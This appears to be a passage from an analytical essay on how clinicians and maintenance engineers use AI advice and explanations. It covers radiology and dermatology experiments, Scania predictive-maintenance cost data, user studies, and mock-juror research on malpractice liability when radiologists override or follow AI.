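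Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on naming skin diseases from photographs. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. They gained most from the prediction without an explanation (25.8 points) and least from written reasons (17.7), though chance could explain the difference. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. The researchers conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them from the AI's errors.

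This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because someone who is right 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who were more often "deferential" than the physicians. But the researchers counted anyone who was right only when the AI was right as deferential. On such a hard task, that could include people who ignored the AI and made their own mistakes.

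The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better with the AI's written reasons than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). This could help in practice, because a physician who knows when she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague. The experiment did not allow either.

### Do reasons help trained readers spot errors?

Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists who received the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

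However, the groups didn't receive equally good advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained itself step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step group still had a significant advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this test used fewer cases and might have missed a modest effect.

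The explanations don't seem to have helped the radiologists reject bad advice. When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, they followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the step-by-step explanation and 30.6% with the short answer. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step reasons were correct and 94.0% if the reasons contained an error. If the radiologists had been judging the diagnosis by the reasons, they should have followed it less often when the reasons were faulty.

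Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, following its first suggestion 80% of the time when that suggestion and its justification were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and discourage people from considering anything else. All these rates come from very few cases, since GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

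*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Written explanations made participants more likely to follow correct AI advice (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). But participants corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against treating these results as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

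Feature attributions may also make people feel less responsible. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether 12 cars were each worth more than $15,000, with help from an AI set up to be wrong half the time. The roughly half who saw Shapley-based attributions found the AI more transparent than the others did. Participants who found it more transparent also held it more responsible for the result, and those who held it more responsible switched from a correct answer to a wrong one more often.

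If this relationship is causal, an explanation could weaken the sense of accountability that leads people to check. But the researchers randomly assigned only the attributions, not people's feelings about the AI, so someone who already trusted it may have rated it as both transparent and responsible. The correlation between seeing the attributions and being misled was only 0.105, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group this size.

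### The effort of using an explanation

Even a good explanation takes time to read. In the radiology experiment, the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the short answers. At a normal reading speed of around 240 words a minute, the explanations take about half a minute longer to read per case, or roughly 35 minutes longer for the 67 flags in the thousand-scan example.

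Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured how demanding explanations feel. They asked 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast tissue in ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without the AI, then ten at each of four stages. The AI first showed its diagnosis, then also its probabilities, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally which parts of that location it was more or less confident about. After each stage, the clinicians rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales, using two questions based on the NASA-TLX.

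None of the added information significantly changed mental demand. Stress was 0.39 points higher when the tumour's location first appeared than when clinicians saw only the diagnosis. It was not significantly higher at the last stage, which also showed the location, so the increase may have been due to chance or a reaction to something new. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could have made the later images feel easier and hidden some of the effort of using the explanations.

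The results on trust and accuracy depend on the model's stated confidence. When that confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no confidence score, which seems sensible. Rezaeian and colleagues claim that high confidence substantially increased trust, but their analysis shows only a small rise that chance could explain (p = 0.169).

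The study reports that high confidence reduced accuracy by 1.5 points and attributes this to overreliance, but it lists an 8.7-point drop with low confidence as not significant. It is hard to explain how one small experiment could estimate the two effects with such different precision, and one of the numbers may be a misprint. The study is weaker evidence for overreliance than for the claim that low confidence makes clinicians cautious.

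### When an explanation makes an error easy to see

*In Search of Verifiability* offers a way to reconcile these conflicting results, arguing that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the output. Its main example is a maze. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. A stricter version of the claim would be that explanations help only when detecting a wrong output with them takes less effort than doing the task unaided.

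The factory experiment fits this well. Without a heat map, a worker had to search the whole board for a missing or faulty part. With one, she could go straight to the marked part and compare it with the same part in the reference picture. If the AI had raised a false alarm, she would see that the two matched. A radiologist with a heat map of a chest x-ray also knows where to look, but she has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison. She still has to judge whether a shadow is a lesion, which is often the hard part.

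Checking a model's written reasons is often no easier than solving the original problem. A radiologist can confirm that a patient has liver masses and bone lesions, but to decide whether these point to one cancer or another, she has to make the diagnosis herself. Checking is even harder for members of the public, who can see that a mole is lopsided once GPT-4V has pointed it out but don't know how lopsided a harmless mole can be.

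The strict claim still goes too far, because the radiologists with heat maps became more accurate without catching more of the AI's errors. An explanation can also help by persuading people to accept correct outputs they would otherwise have rejected. That benefit depends on the model being right more often than the person when the two disagree, and the same persuasion can do harm in cases where the model is weak. The claim is more convincing if it is limited to catching errors.

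Even then, the evidence is thin. The factory workers caught more errors with the heat map but were no faster, so the experiment doesn't show that checking took less time. The factory and hospital experiments also differed in the quality of the AI and the difficulty of the task. A direct test would give some inspectors the heat map, some the reference picture, some both and some neither. If the claim is right, the heat map should help inspectors catch errors mainly when they also have the reference picture.

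For the radiologist with the head scans, this suggests that the most useful part of an explanation is a pointer to evidence she can examine. The chest radiologists at Urbanside got such a pointer from a plain circle on the scan, which gave no reasons. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a language model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that improving justifications on this measure requires adding suitable information from outside the model, which is compatible with the radiologists' need for evidence they can examine.

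A pointer can still make checking less thorough. In the earlier example, the radiologist spent 134 minutes checking flags and caught 80% of the false ones, or about 39. Suppose a heat map halves the time but also makes the flags more convincing, so that she catches only 60%, or about 29, in 67 minutes. By the formula, checking has become more worthwhile, because she finds a false flag every 2.3 minutes instead of every 3.4, but ten more patients get a report of a bleed they don't have.

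A heat map would probably not help the radiologist find the two bleeds that the model missed. If the model found no sign of blood, it has nothing to highlight, and the radiologist must search those 933 scans as before.

### Models simple enough to read

A developer can also avoid the fidelity problem by building a model that needs no separate explanation. Senoner and colleagues describe *inherently interpretable* models as ones whose decision-making people can inspect directly. Examples are a linear regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds the results, and a small decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions.

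Suppose a pump model gives three points for high vibration, two for high temperature and two more if both are high, and raises an alarm at five points. Today the pump scores seven. The score drops to three if the temperature reading is false and to two if the vibration reading is false, so either error would cancel the alarm. The engineer can work this out at her desk, which she couldn't do with the Shapley values, and then start with the sensor that is easier to test. She can also object to the rule itself, for example because this pump always runs hot in summer.

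Advocates of interpretable models can point out that explanations of an opaque model are only approximations. Matschak and colleagues note that these may be incomplete, imprecise or even misleading. An explanation that captured everything the model does would be as complicated as the model. Anything simpler must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. When a worker has to answer for a decision, it seems better to give her a model whose rules she can follow than an approximate explanation of an opaque one.

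The main reply is that people adopt complex models because they predict better. This argument is strong for images, because a head scan consists of millions of brightness values and it is hard to imagine a short list of rules that could reliably diagnose from them. If a readable model found 80% of bleeds instead of 90%, it would miss four per 1,000 scans instead of two. A radiologist who catches 80% of the opaque model's misses would have to catch 90% of the readable model's to leave as few bleeds undetected. She might manage it if she could tell from the rules which bleeds the model can't find, but a hospital would have to measure this before relying on it.

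The argument is weaker for a pump with a few meaningful readings, because a simple model may lose little or no accuracy there. A plant can check this by testing a simple model and an opaque one on its own records.

A second reply is that a model with readable rules can still be wrong. The pump may score seven points and have a good bearing, so the engineer still needs her handheld meter to check it. A decision tree with hundreds of branches also isn't readable in practice. If people trust a model more because it seems transparent, as the car-price experiment suggests, they may check a readable model less carefully than an opaque one.

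The choice between models should therefore depend on how well people decide with each one, as well as on its accuracy alone. The Siemens AI had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, but workers who saw only its score reached 88.6%, because they rejected some of its correct outputs and accepted some of its wrong ones. In that factory, a readable model with 92% accuracy might have led to better decisions than the opaque score, if the workers could tell when to believe it.

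## How do these problems appear in predictive maintenance?

When a model raises an alarm, a maintenance engineer must decide whether to believe it. She then needs to find out whether it was right, or she won't get better at judging later alarms. Both tasks are usually harder for her than for a radiologist.

### From a sensor to a work order

In the cooling pump example, whose numbers are invented, a sensor on the housing normally measures vibration of about 2 millimetres per second, but today it reads 5.5. That reading may be wrong. Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) note in *SCANIA Component X dataset* that updating a truck's software can reset the counters that record its use. In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) found brief glitches and lasting downward steps in the same data. A downward step makes a worn part look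 less used than it is. On the pump, a second reading with a handheld meter can expose a loose or faulty sensor.

The software then turns the reading into an *anomaly score*. A simple score is the reading's distance from the pump's usual value divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the readings normally vary. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is (5.5 − 2)/0.5 = 7, which would trigger an alarm at a plant that set its threshold at 4. Real systems combine many sensors, but their scores also measure only how unusual the readings are, so the engineer should check the pump's load and speed for the same hours.

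To locate the fault, she can examine the *vibration spectrum*, which splits the shaking into its frequencies. Each time a ball in the bearing rolls over a pit in the outer ring, it gives a small knock. If the outer ring stays still while the shaft turns, the number of knocks per second is

(n/2) × r × (1 − (d/D) × cos θ).

Here *n* is the number of balls, *r* is the number of shaft turns per second, *d* is the diameter of a ball, *D* is the diameter of the circle the balls' centres follow, and θ is the angle at which the balls press against the ring. With nine balls, 25 turns per second, a d/D of 0.2 and an angle of zero, the result is 4.5 × 25 × 0.8 = 90 per second. For a pit in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus and the result is 135 per second. An unbalanced rotor shakes the pump once per turn, or 25 times a second.

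An engineer who finds a peak at 90 with her own meter has evidence, independent of the model, that the outer ring is damaged. An oil sample can add to this evidence, because metal particles in the oil suggest that a part is wearing, though they don't always show which one.

The estimate of remaining life is the hardest output to check. Suppose a plant stops its pumps when vibration reaches 7.5 millimetres per second, and one pump is at 5.5 and rising by 1 per week. At that rate it will reach the limit in two weeks, but if the true rate is 0.5 per week, it will take four. A model trained on many past failures may predict the rise more accurately, but the engineer can check its estimate only by measuring again a few days later to see whether the trend has held.

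Finally, someone has to turn the forecast into a job. *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH* (Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin, 2024) describes how Canadian mines do this. A worker writes a work order. A planner validates it, orders the parts, works out how many people the job needs, and often books the machine into the workshop. A supervisor on site then assigns the mechanics, who may receive an order that contains only "replace drive-end bearing" and none of the engineer's doubts.

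| Step | What can mislead the model | What a technician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Loose sensor, reset counter | Second reading with a handheld meter |
| Anomaly score | Change in load or speed | Operating log, inspection of the running pump |
| Fault diagnosis | Another part with a similar pattern | Vibration spectrum, oil sample |
| Remaining life | Change in the rate of wear | Repeat measurement some days later |
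| Work order | Any of the errors above | Teardown (taking the removed part apart) |

The teardown gives the best evidence about the part's condition, but it comes after the plant has already paid for the repair.

### The Scania trucks

Manufacturers rarely publish maintenance data, partly because the data reveal how often their products fail. But Scania, the Swedish truck maker, released records from 33,641 trucks for an engine part it calls Component X. Researchers use a truck's readings so far to predict how close the part is to failure. Kharazian and colleagues define five classes by the number of "time steps" left before failure, but they don't disclose how long a time step is. Scania's experts assigned a cost to each kind of mistake.

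| Actual class | Time steps to failure | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 48 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 24 to 48 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 to 24 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 to 12 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 to 6 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The top row shows the costs of unnecessary checks by a mechanic. The costs of 200 and above are for warnings that come too late or not at all, which can lead to a roadside breakdown. The worst miss costs 50 times as much as the worst false alarm.

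Dimidov and colleagues trained 30 models on 23,550 of the trucks. They chose the one with the lowest total cost on a second group and tested it on the remaining 5,045.

| Actual class | Trucks | Model chose class 4 | Model chose class 1, 2 or 3 | Model chose class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,903 | 2,928 | 219 | 1,756 |
| 1 | 26 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 41 | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 51 | 1 | 8 |
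| Total | 5,045 | 3,052 | 223 | 1,770 |

The model put 3,052 trucks, 60% of the fleet, in the most urgent class. Of these, 2,928 (96%) belonged to class 0, meaning no failure was near. The model found 51 of the 60 trucks closest to failure, but a random 60% of the fleet would have included about 36 of them.

The urgent label also gives a planner little help with timing. Of the 82 trucks in the three middle classes, the model classified one correctly and put 73 in class 4. A flagged truck that has a problem might therefore need attention at once or run for another 40 time steps. The model is more useful when it puts a truck in class 0. Of the 1,770 trucks it put there, only 14 (0.8%) were within 48 time steps of failure, compared with 2.8% of the whole test group.

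An explanation of the flags might not help the mechanic much. When Dimidov and colleagues calculated Shapley values, the most influential input overall was how long the truck had been using the component, which gives a mechanic nothing to inspect. Oddly, low to medium values pushed the model towards predicting an imminent failure. This may partly be an artefact of the training data, where a truck's record stops when a workshop repairs the part, so records that end in a repair may tend to be shorter.

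These figures describe a research model, and Kharazian and colleagues warn that Scania may have changed the repair frequencies in the data to protect confidential information. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of the false alarms in Scania's own workshops.

### Why the cheapest model raises so many false alarms

The large number of alarms follows from the costs. Suppose a truck belongs to class 4 (about to fail) with probability *p* and otherwise to class 0 (healthy). Flagging it as urgent costs 10 if it is healthy, so the expected cost of flagging is 10 × (1 − *p*). The expected cost of leaving it alone is 500 × *p*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when *p* is more than 10/510, or about 2%. A model that minimises expected cost should send up to 49 healthy trucks to the workshop to catch one that is about to fail.

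Even crude policies show the effect. These are their total costs on the 5,045 test trucks.

| Policy | Trucks in class 4 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put every truck in class 0 | 0 | 56,100 |
| Put every truck in class 4 | 5,045 | 49,671 |
| Model by Dimidov and colleagues | 3,052 | 37,733 |

Calling in every truck costs less than calling in none. Dimidov and colleagues compare their result with an earlier model whose reported cost was 49,671, the same as in the second row, so that model may have flagged every truck. They acknowledge that so many false positives turn predictive maintenance into a kind of preventive maintenance, in which a workshop services vehicles regardless of their condition.

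Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, generalize the rule: if a plant acts on every alarm, the model saves money as long as the share of alarms that are correct exceeds the cost of maintenance divided by the cost of a failure. For example, if replacing a pump bearing costs €2,000 and an unexpected failure costs €20,000, each correct alarm saves €18,000 and each false one wastes €2,000. The model then pays for itself with up to nine false alarms for every correct one. If an engineer first inspects the pump for €200, that limit rises to about 90 false alarms for every correct one.

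So a plant can have a good financial reason to accept a model whose alarms are nearly always false. But these calculations assume the ninetieth inspection is as careful as the first. If each workshop check took an hour, Scania's mechanics would spend about 60 hours for each truck they found in the most urgent class. By then they would have good reason to expect to find nothing, and they might look less closely.

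The savings depend heavily on how carefully mechanics check the flagged trucks. The total of 37,733 assumes that every correct flag leads to a repair. If mechanics did every check but missed 38% of the faults, and each missed fault cost as much as if the model had put the truck in class 0, the total would rise to about 56,100, the same as with no alarms. In the earlier formula for when a check is worth its cost, the model's designers set the loss at a fixed, high value and did not allow for any fall in the chance that a check reveals the fault.

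False alarms can also do direct harm. Experts interviewed for *A cross-sector analysis of human and organisational factors* (2017), by Golightly, Kefalidou and Sharples, pointed out that inspection and maintenance can introduce faults. For example, a mechanic who opens a healthy pump may reassemble it incorrectly.

A company could include some of these effects in its costs. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* describes a model that gives each truck a risk score and then sets the alarm threshold using Scania's costs. If the experts priced an unnecessary check at 50 instead of 10, the threshold in the simple example would rise from 2% to 9%, and the workshop would check fewer trucks.

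Which model is best can also depend on how much a false alarm costs. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares several fault detectors and finds that one is cheaper than another only if a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed fault. The comparison counts each short window of sensor data separately, but according to the paper, real costs also depend on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms about one fault add to the cost.

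Explanations can lower costs too, if they help a mechanic find the fault faster, but Hughes and colleagues argue that these savings can't always make up for lower accuracy. They simulated 300 components with an accurate opaque model and a less accurate explainable one. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, the explanations had to cut maintenance costs by 37% to make up for the lower accuracy. When it cost less than 22% as much, even free maintenance would not have been enough. The exact limits apply only to that simulation, but the results weaken the case for an explainable model when it is noticeably less accurate and failures are very expensive.

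### What a replaced part can no longer show

Suppose the engineer believes the alarm and replaces the bearing, and the pump then runs smoothly for months. She would see the same result whether the old bearing had been about to fail or had been healthy.

The records may make the alarm look right in either case. Kharazian and colleagues explain that a component counts as failed in the Scania data if a workshop changed it or marked it as repaired. This label applies to 2,272 of the 23,550 training trucks. A part that a cautious mechanic replaced early would get the same label as one that broke down on the road. For the other 21,278 trucks, the study ended before any repair, so nobody knows when the part would have failed.

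In an invented example, a plant replaces all 100 bearings that its model flags, although only 20 would have failed soon. Its records show 100 replacements and no breakdowns among the flagged bearings. If the plant counts every replacement as a failure, the model's false discovery rate appears to be zero, when it was 80%. A new model trained on these records would learn that all 100 patterns of readings lead to failure, and it might repeat the false alarms with more confidence.

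People can also wrongly conclude that a model is reliable. If an engineer trusts a model because its last nine alarms seemed correct, she has a good reason only if someone examined the nine bearings she replaced. Otherwise, she may know only that nothing broke after she replaced them, which could also have happened if the old bearings were healthy.

Missed faults are much easier to notice than false alarms, because the pump stops without warning. So a plant may learn of most of its model's misses but few of its false alarms, and lower the alarm threshold after each breakdown. The radiologist, by contrast, can often recognise a false flag by looking at the scan, but may never learn of a bleed that she and the model both missed.

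Medicine has better follow-up for many diagnoses because they concern the patient's present condition. If a model flags a head scan, a later scan can test the finding, and a pathologist can examine a tissue sample from a suspected tumour. Predictions about patients are harder to test. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give a child antibiotics early and the child stays well, the treatment may have worked or the child may never have been in danger. Hospitals can compare wards or patients with and without the alert, but they can't withhold treatment from a child who seems to need it just to test the alert.

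After replacing a flagged bearing, a plant can cut it open to check the alarm. A deep pit in the ring shows that the alarm had a real cause, and smooth rings suggest that it didn't. Moderate wear is harder to interpret, because the bearing might have lasted another week or another year. To find out, the plant could instead run the old bearing on a test rig until it fails. If a spare pump is ready to take over and a failure would endanger nobody, the engineer could also leave a flagged pump running and watch it.

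The plant could examine a random sample instead of every part. If it checked 20 of the 100 bearings and found 4 close to failure, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct alarms would run from about 6% to 44%. That range is wide, but it would show that most of the alarms were probably false. Someone would have to pay for the mechanic's time and make sure the findings reached the people who maintain the model.

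### The few studies of users

Studies give conflicting accounts of how maintenance workers treat opaque AI models. Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* that earlier research repeatedly found that decision-makers reject a system's advice. They drew ten propositions about behaviour in maintenance from other research on why people accept such systems, and discussed them with six experts. They conclude that people are more likely to use a system if they trust the model and its makers, keep some control over the decision, have enough mental capacity to deal with it, and work in an organisation that gives the decision to the right person.

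Golightly and colleagues interviewed 13 experts on remote monitoring, from fields such as rail, manufacturing and nuclear power. Their accounts suggest that some of this reluctance is reasonable. Suppliers sometimes sell a "black box" whose alarm thresholds come from another industry, and a customer can't tell whether they suit its own machines. A plant with boxes from two suppliers may not know whether their warnings are comparable. One expert said "it is a black box for a reason", meaning the secrecy can hide basic flaws. Displays that reduce everything to red, amber and green also hide uncertainty and can create false trust.

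The experts also described extra work. A plant has to run the new system alongside its old inspections until it knows the system works, which can take several years. During that time staff must also learn the technology and interpret unfamiliar data by hand, even though the company may have bought the system to save labour. These interviews took place about a decade ago, and only four of the 13 experts had the job of deploying and running such systems inside a company, so the interviews are better evidence about projects than about how mechanics make decisions.

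Robatto Simard and colleagues saw much less resistance. They asked nine maintenance experts from five mines in eastern Canada to plan work with a prototype that predicted when equipment would fail. Seven based their decisions on its suggestions without questioning them. Participants averaged 4.8 out of 7 on a questionnaire about willingness to rely on the system. Yet they also tended to agree strongly that they wished they had a good way to monitor its decisions.

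The difference may come from the setting. Following a wrong suggestion in the prototype had no consequences, and the researchers had left out parts and staffing, which planners normally have to consider. The researchers suggest that the system's high confidence scores and the lack of other information encouraged people to accept its advice. They did not measure the quality of the resulting schedules, so we can't tell whether the seven were over-relying on the system.

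Six of the nine ranked the fullest explanation first. It combined a confidence score, a suggested action and a graph of remaining life. Some preferred the graph even though they did not fully understand it at first glance, while two found it too hard to understand to be useful. *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems* (Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues, 2025) also found that both novices and experts strongly prefer visual explanations. But the users in that study cared more about a system's performance and the effort it demands than about its transparency. Neither study shows that the explanations people like help them to catch errors.

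Two other studies compared systems with and without explanations. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) had three experienced operators of an industrial press respond to four simulated faults. One display gave only warnings and error codes, while the other added causes, confidence and recommended actions. Apak reports that the operators put more effort into interpreting the display without explanations and that their trust was steadier with explanations.

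The operators filled in the NASA-TLX and a trust questionnaire, but the paper doesn't report scores from either, or any figures for accuracy or response time. The operators saw the same faults with both displays, so they may have found the second round easier because they remembered the first. With only three operators and no statistical test, the study can't show that explanations reduced workload, though it is useful as a source of ideas for a larger experiment.

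*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021), the most carefully controlled experiment, found no clear benefit from explaining a decision aid's answers. In the experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system were working normally, slightly faulty or failing. The aid suggested an answer and was wrong in 8 of 48 trials. Depending on the round, it also showed how much each sensor reading had contributed to its answer, the if-then rules behind the answer, both, or neither.

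None of these additions significantly changed the students' accuracy, reliance on the aid, trust, confidence, response times or NASA-TLX workload. A modest benefit remains possible, because the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when students saw the sensors' contributions, a result close to statistical significance (p = 0.06). Each round contained only two wrong suggestions, too few to measure well how often students rejected them.

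The study's design may explain why the additions had so little effect. Every student had learned a procedure for finding the answer from the sensor graphs and a table of thresholds, which were on the screen in every round, so the explanation gave them little new evidence. In the Siemens factory, by contrast, the heat map showed workers which part of a circuit board to compare with a good one. A maintenance explanation might help more if it showed the engineer where to look, for example by naming the sensor and the frequency to check for a peak.

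The literature on explaining maintenance models is much larger than these small studies might suggest. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a systematic review, covers 63 articles on explainable systems that keep a person involved in the decision. It reports a shortage of empirical work on whether generative AI, such as a language model that words the explanation, makes these systems more usable or trustworthy. The systems still need testing with the people who will use them. The three user tests described here had 36 participants in total, 24 of them students, and none followed people at work with real machines.

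### Who signs for the machine?

Civil aviation has the clearest rules about signatures. Both European and US rules require a person to sign for maintenance work, whatever prompted it, including a model's prediction. Under European rules, authorised staff must issue a *certificate of release to service* before an aircraft flies again after maintenance. They certify that the organisation has properly carried out the work ordered and that they know of nothing that would endanger the flight. Under US rules, the signature approves the aircraft's return to service only for the work performed.

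The person who signs for maintenance vouches for the work, not for the forecast that prompted it. Suppose a model predicts that a fuel pump will fail and a mechanic replaces it. The signer confirms that the new pump is the right one and works properly, but doesn't confirm that the old one needed replacing. If the mechanic instead inspects the old pump, finds nothing wrong and leaves it in place, someone signs for that inspection, and their name is on the record if the pump fails a week later.

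This gives people a reason to replace the part even when they doubt the alarm. Nobody is likely to blame them for fitting a new pump, and if the old one goes straight to scrap, nobody will find out that the alarm was false. Such caution makes sense when lives depend on the part, but it deprives the model's developers of the evidence they need to reduce false alarms.

When the model raises no alarm, there may be no work order and nothing to sign. In aviation, the approved maintenance programme limits this danger because mechanics must carry out scheduled inspections whether or not a model has flagged anything. An airline that wants to use a model to postpone or drop an inspection has to change the programme through an approved process. The people who approve the change have to judge the model's general reliability, and test results can help them do so.

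Certification can also slow the adoption of these tools. The experts Golightly and colleagues interviewed said stricter regulation generally meant slower adoption. In nuclear power and drug manufacturing, even adding sensors to existing equipment could be difficult, because the company had to make sure the equipment could still be certified.

Mines and factories often divide responsibility less clearly. The planner who validates a work order may never see the machine, and the mechanic who sees whether a part is worn may have had no say in replacing it. Robatto Simard and colleagues note that a bad maintenance schedule can cost a mine millions of dollars in breakdowns and lost production, and that maintenance experts are responsible for the schedule's quality. A planner who accepts the model's suggestions without question is still accountable for the schedule.

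## Who is held responsible when the decision is wrong, and is that fair?

Courts have decided few negligence cases about medical AI, so researchers ask people to act as jurors in hypothetical ones. These experiments suggest that a radiologist who overrides an AI model's correct flag gets more blame than one who makes the same mistake without a model.

### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published the main experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. In each case, the patient or the family was suing. Each participant read one of five versions that differed only in the information about an AI tool, then decided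 whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who found against the radiologist.

| What the version said about AI | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of its unflagged cases are misses | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

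In the bleed case, the share rose from 56.3% to 72.9% (p = 0.01) when the AI correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist overrode it. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was slightly lower than without AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

Stating the error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the differences were only 6 and 7 percentage points, and with about 136 people reading each version, either could easily be due to chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

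Another possible reason is that a false discovery rate of 50% makes a flag seem easier to dismiss, while a false omission rate of 1% makes a bleed the tool missed seem unusually hard to find. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need versions in which the tool rarely raises false flags or often misses bleeds. A flag that is right half the time is also a strong reason to look again, so it is not obvious that the 50% rate should excuse anyone.

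Lawyers could also argue about which number the jury hears, because the share of flags that are false depends on how common bleeds are. For NeuroICH, the family's lawyer could quote the 12% from its published test, while the radiologist's lawyer could quote the 79% that a hospital with few bleeds could expect.

In a follow-up published in Nature Health in March 2026, the same group varied how the radiologist worked. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a patient with a possible stroke. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found a breach of duty. When the radiologist read it first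 without the AI and then again with the flag, 74 of 140 (53%) found one.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the rate without any AI. The result doesn't show that the second reading itself made the difference, because the radiologist in that version had also formed an opinion before seeing the flag. That radiologist missed the bleed both times, so participants may have been giving credit for the care taken.

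### When the model recommends a treatment

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave participants a story in which an AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or five times as much. The physician gives either the recommended dose or the other one, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

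Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants, German adults and German physicians. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
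|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Five times standard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Five times standard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

In 2020, US participants rated the physician 1.2 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose, whichever dose it was. In 2023, the gap was 0.4 points in the same direction. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a replication, but the effect was only about a third as large. Differences in recruitment may explain part of the drop.

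The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the care was adequate. These physicians were more lenient overall than the US or German public. They rated the unusual dose 0.76 points higher if the AI had recommended it, so an AI recommendation may protect a doctor even in courts without juries. But they worked at four academic hospitals, and may have had less experience of such cases than the experts courts appoint.

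### From a vignette to a courtroom

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they can show that the information about the AI changed people's judgements. The results don't measure how often a radiologist would lose in court, where real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other. A patient must also prove that the mistake caused the injury, but the German and US chemotherapy study told participants to assume that it did.

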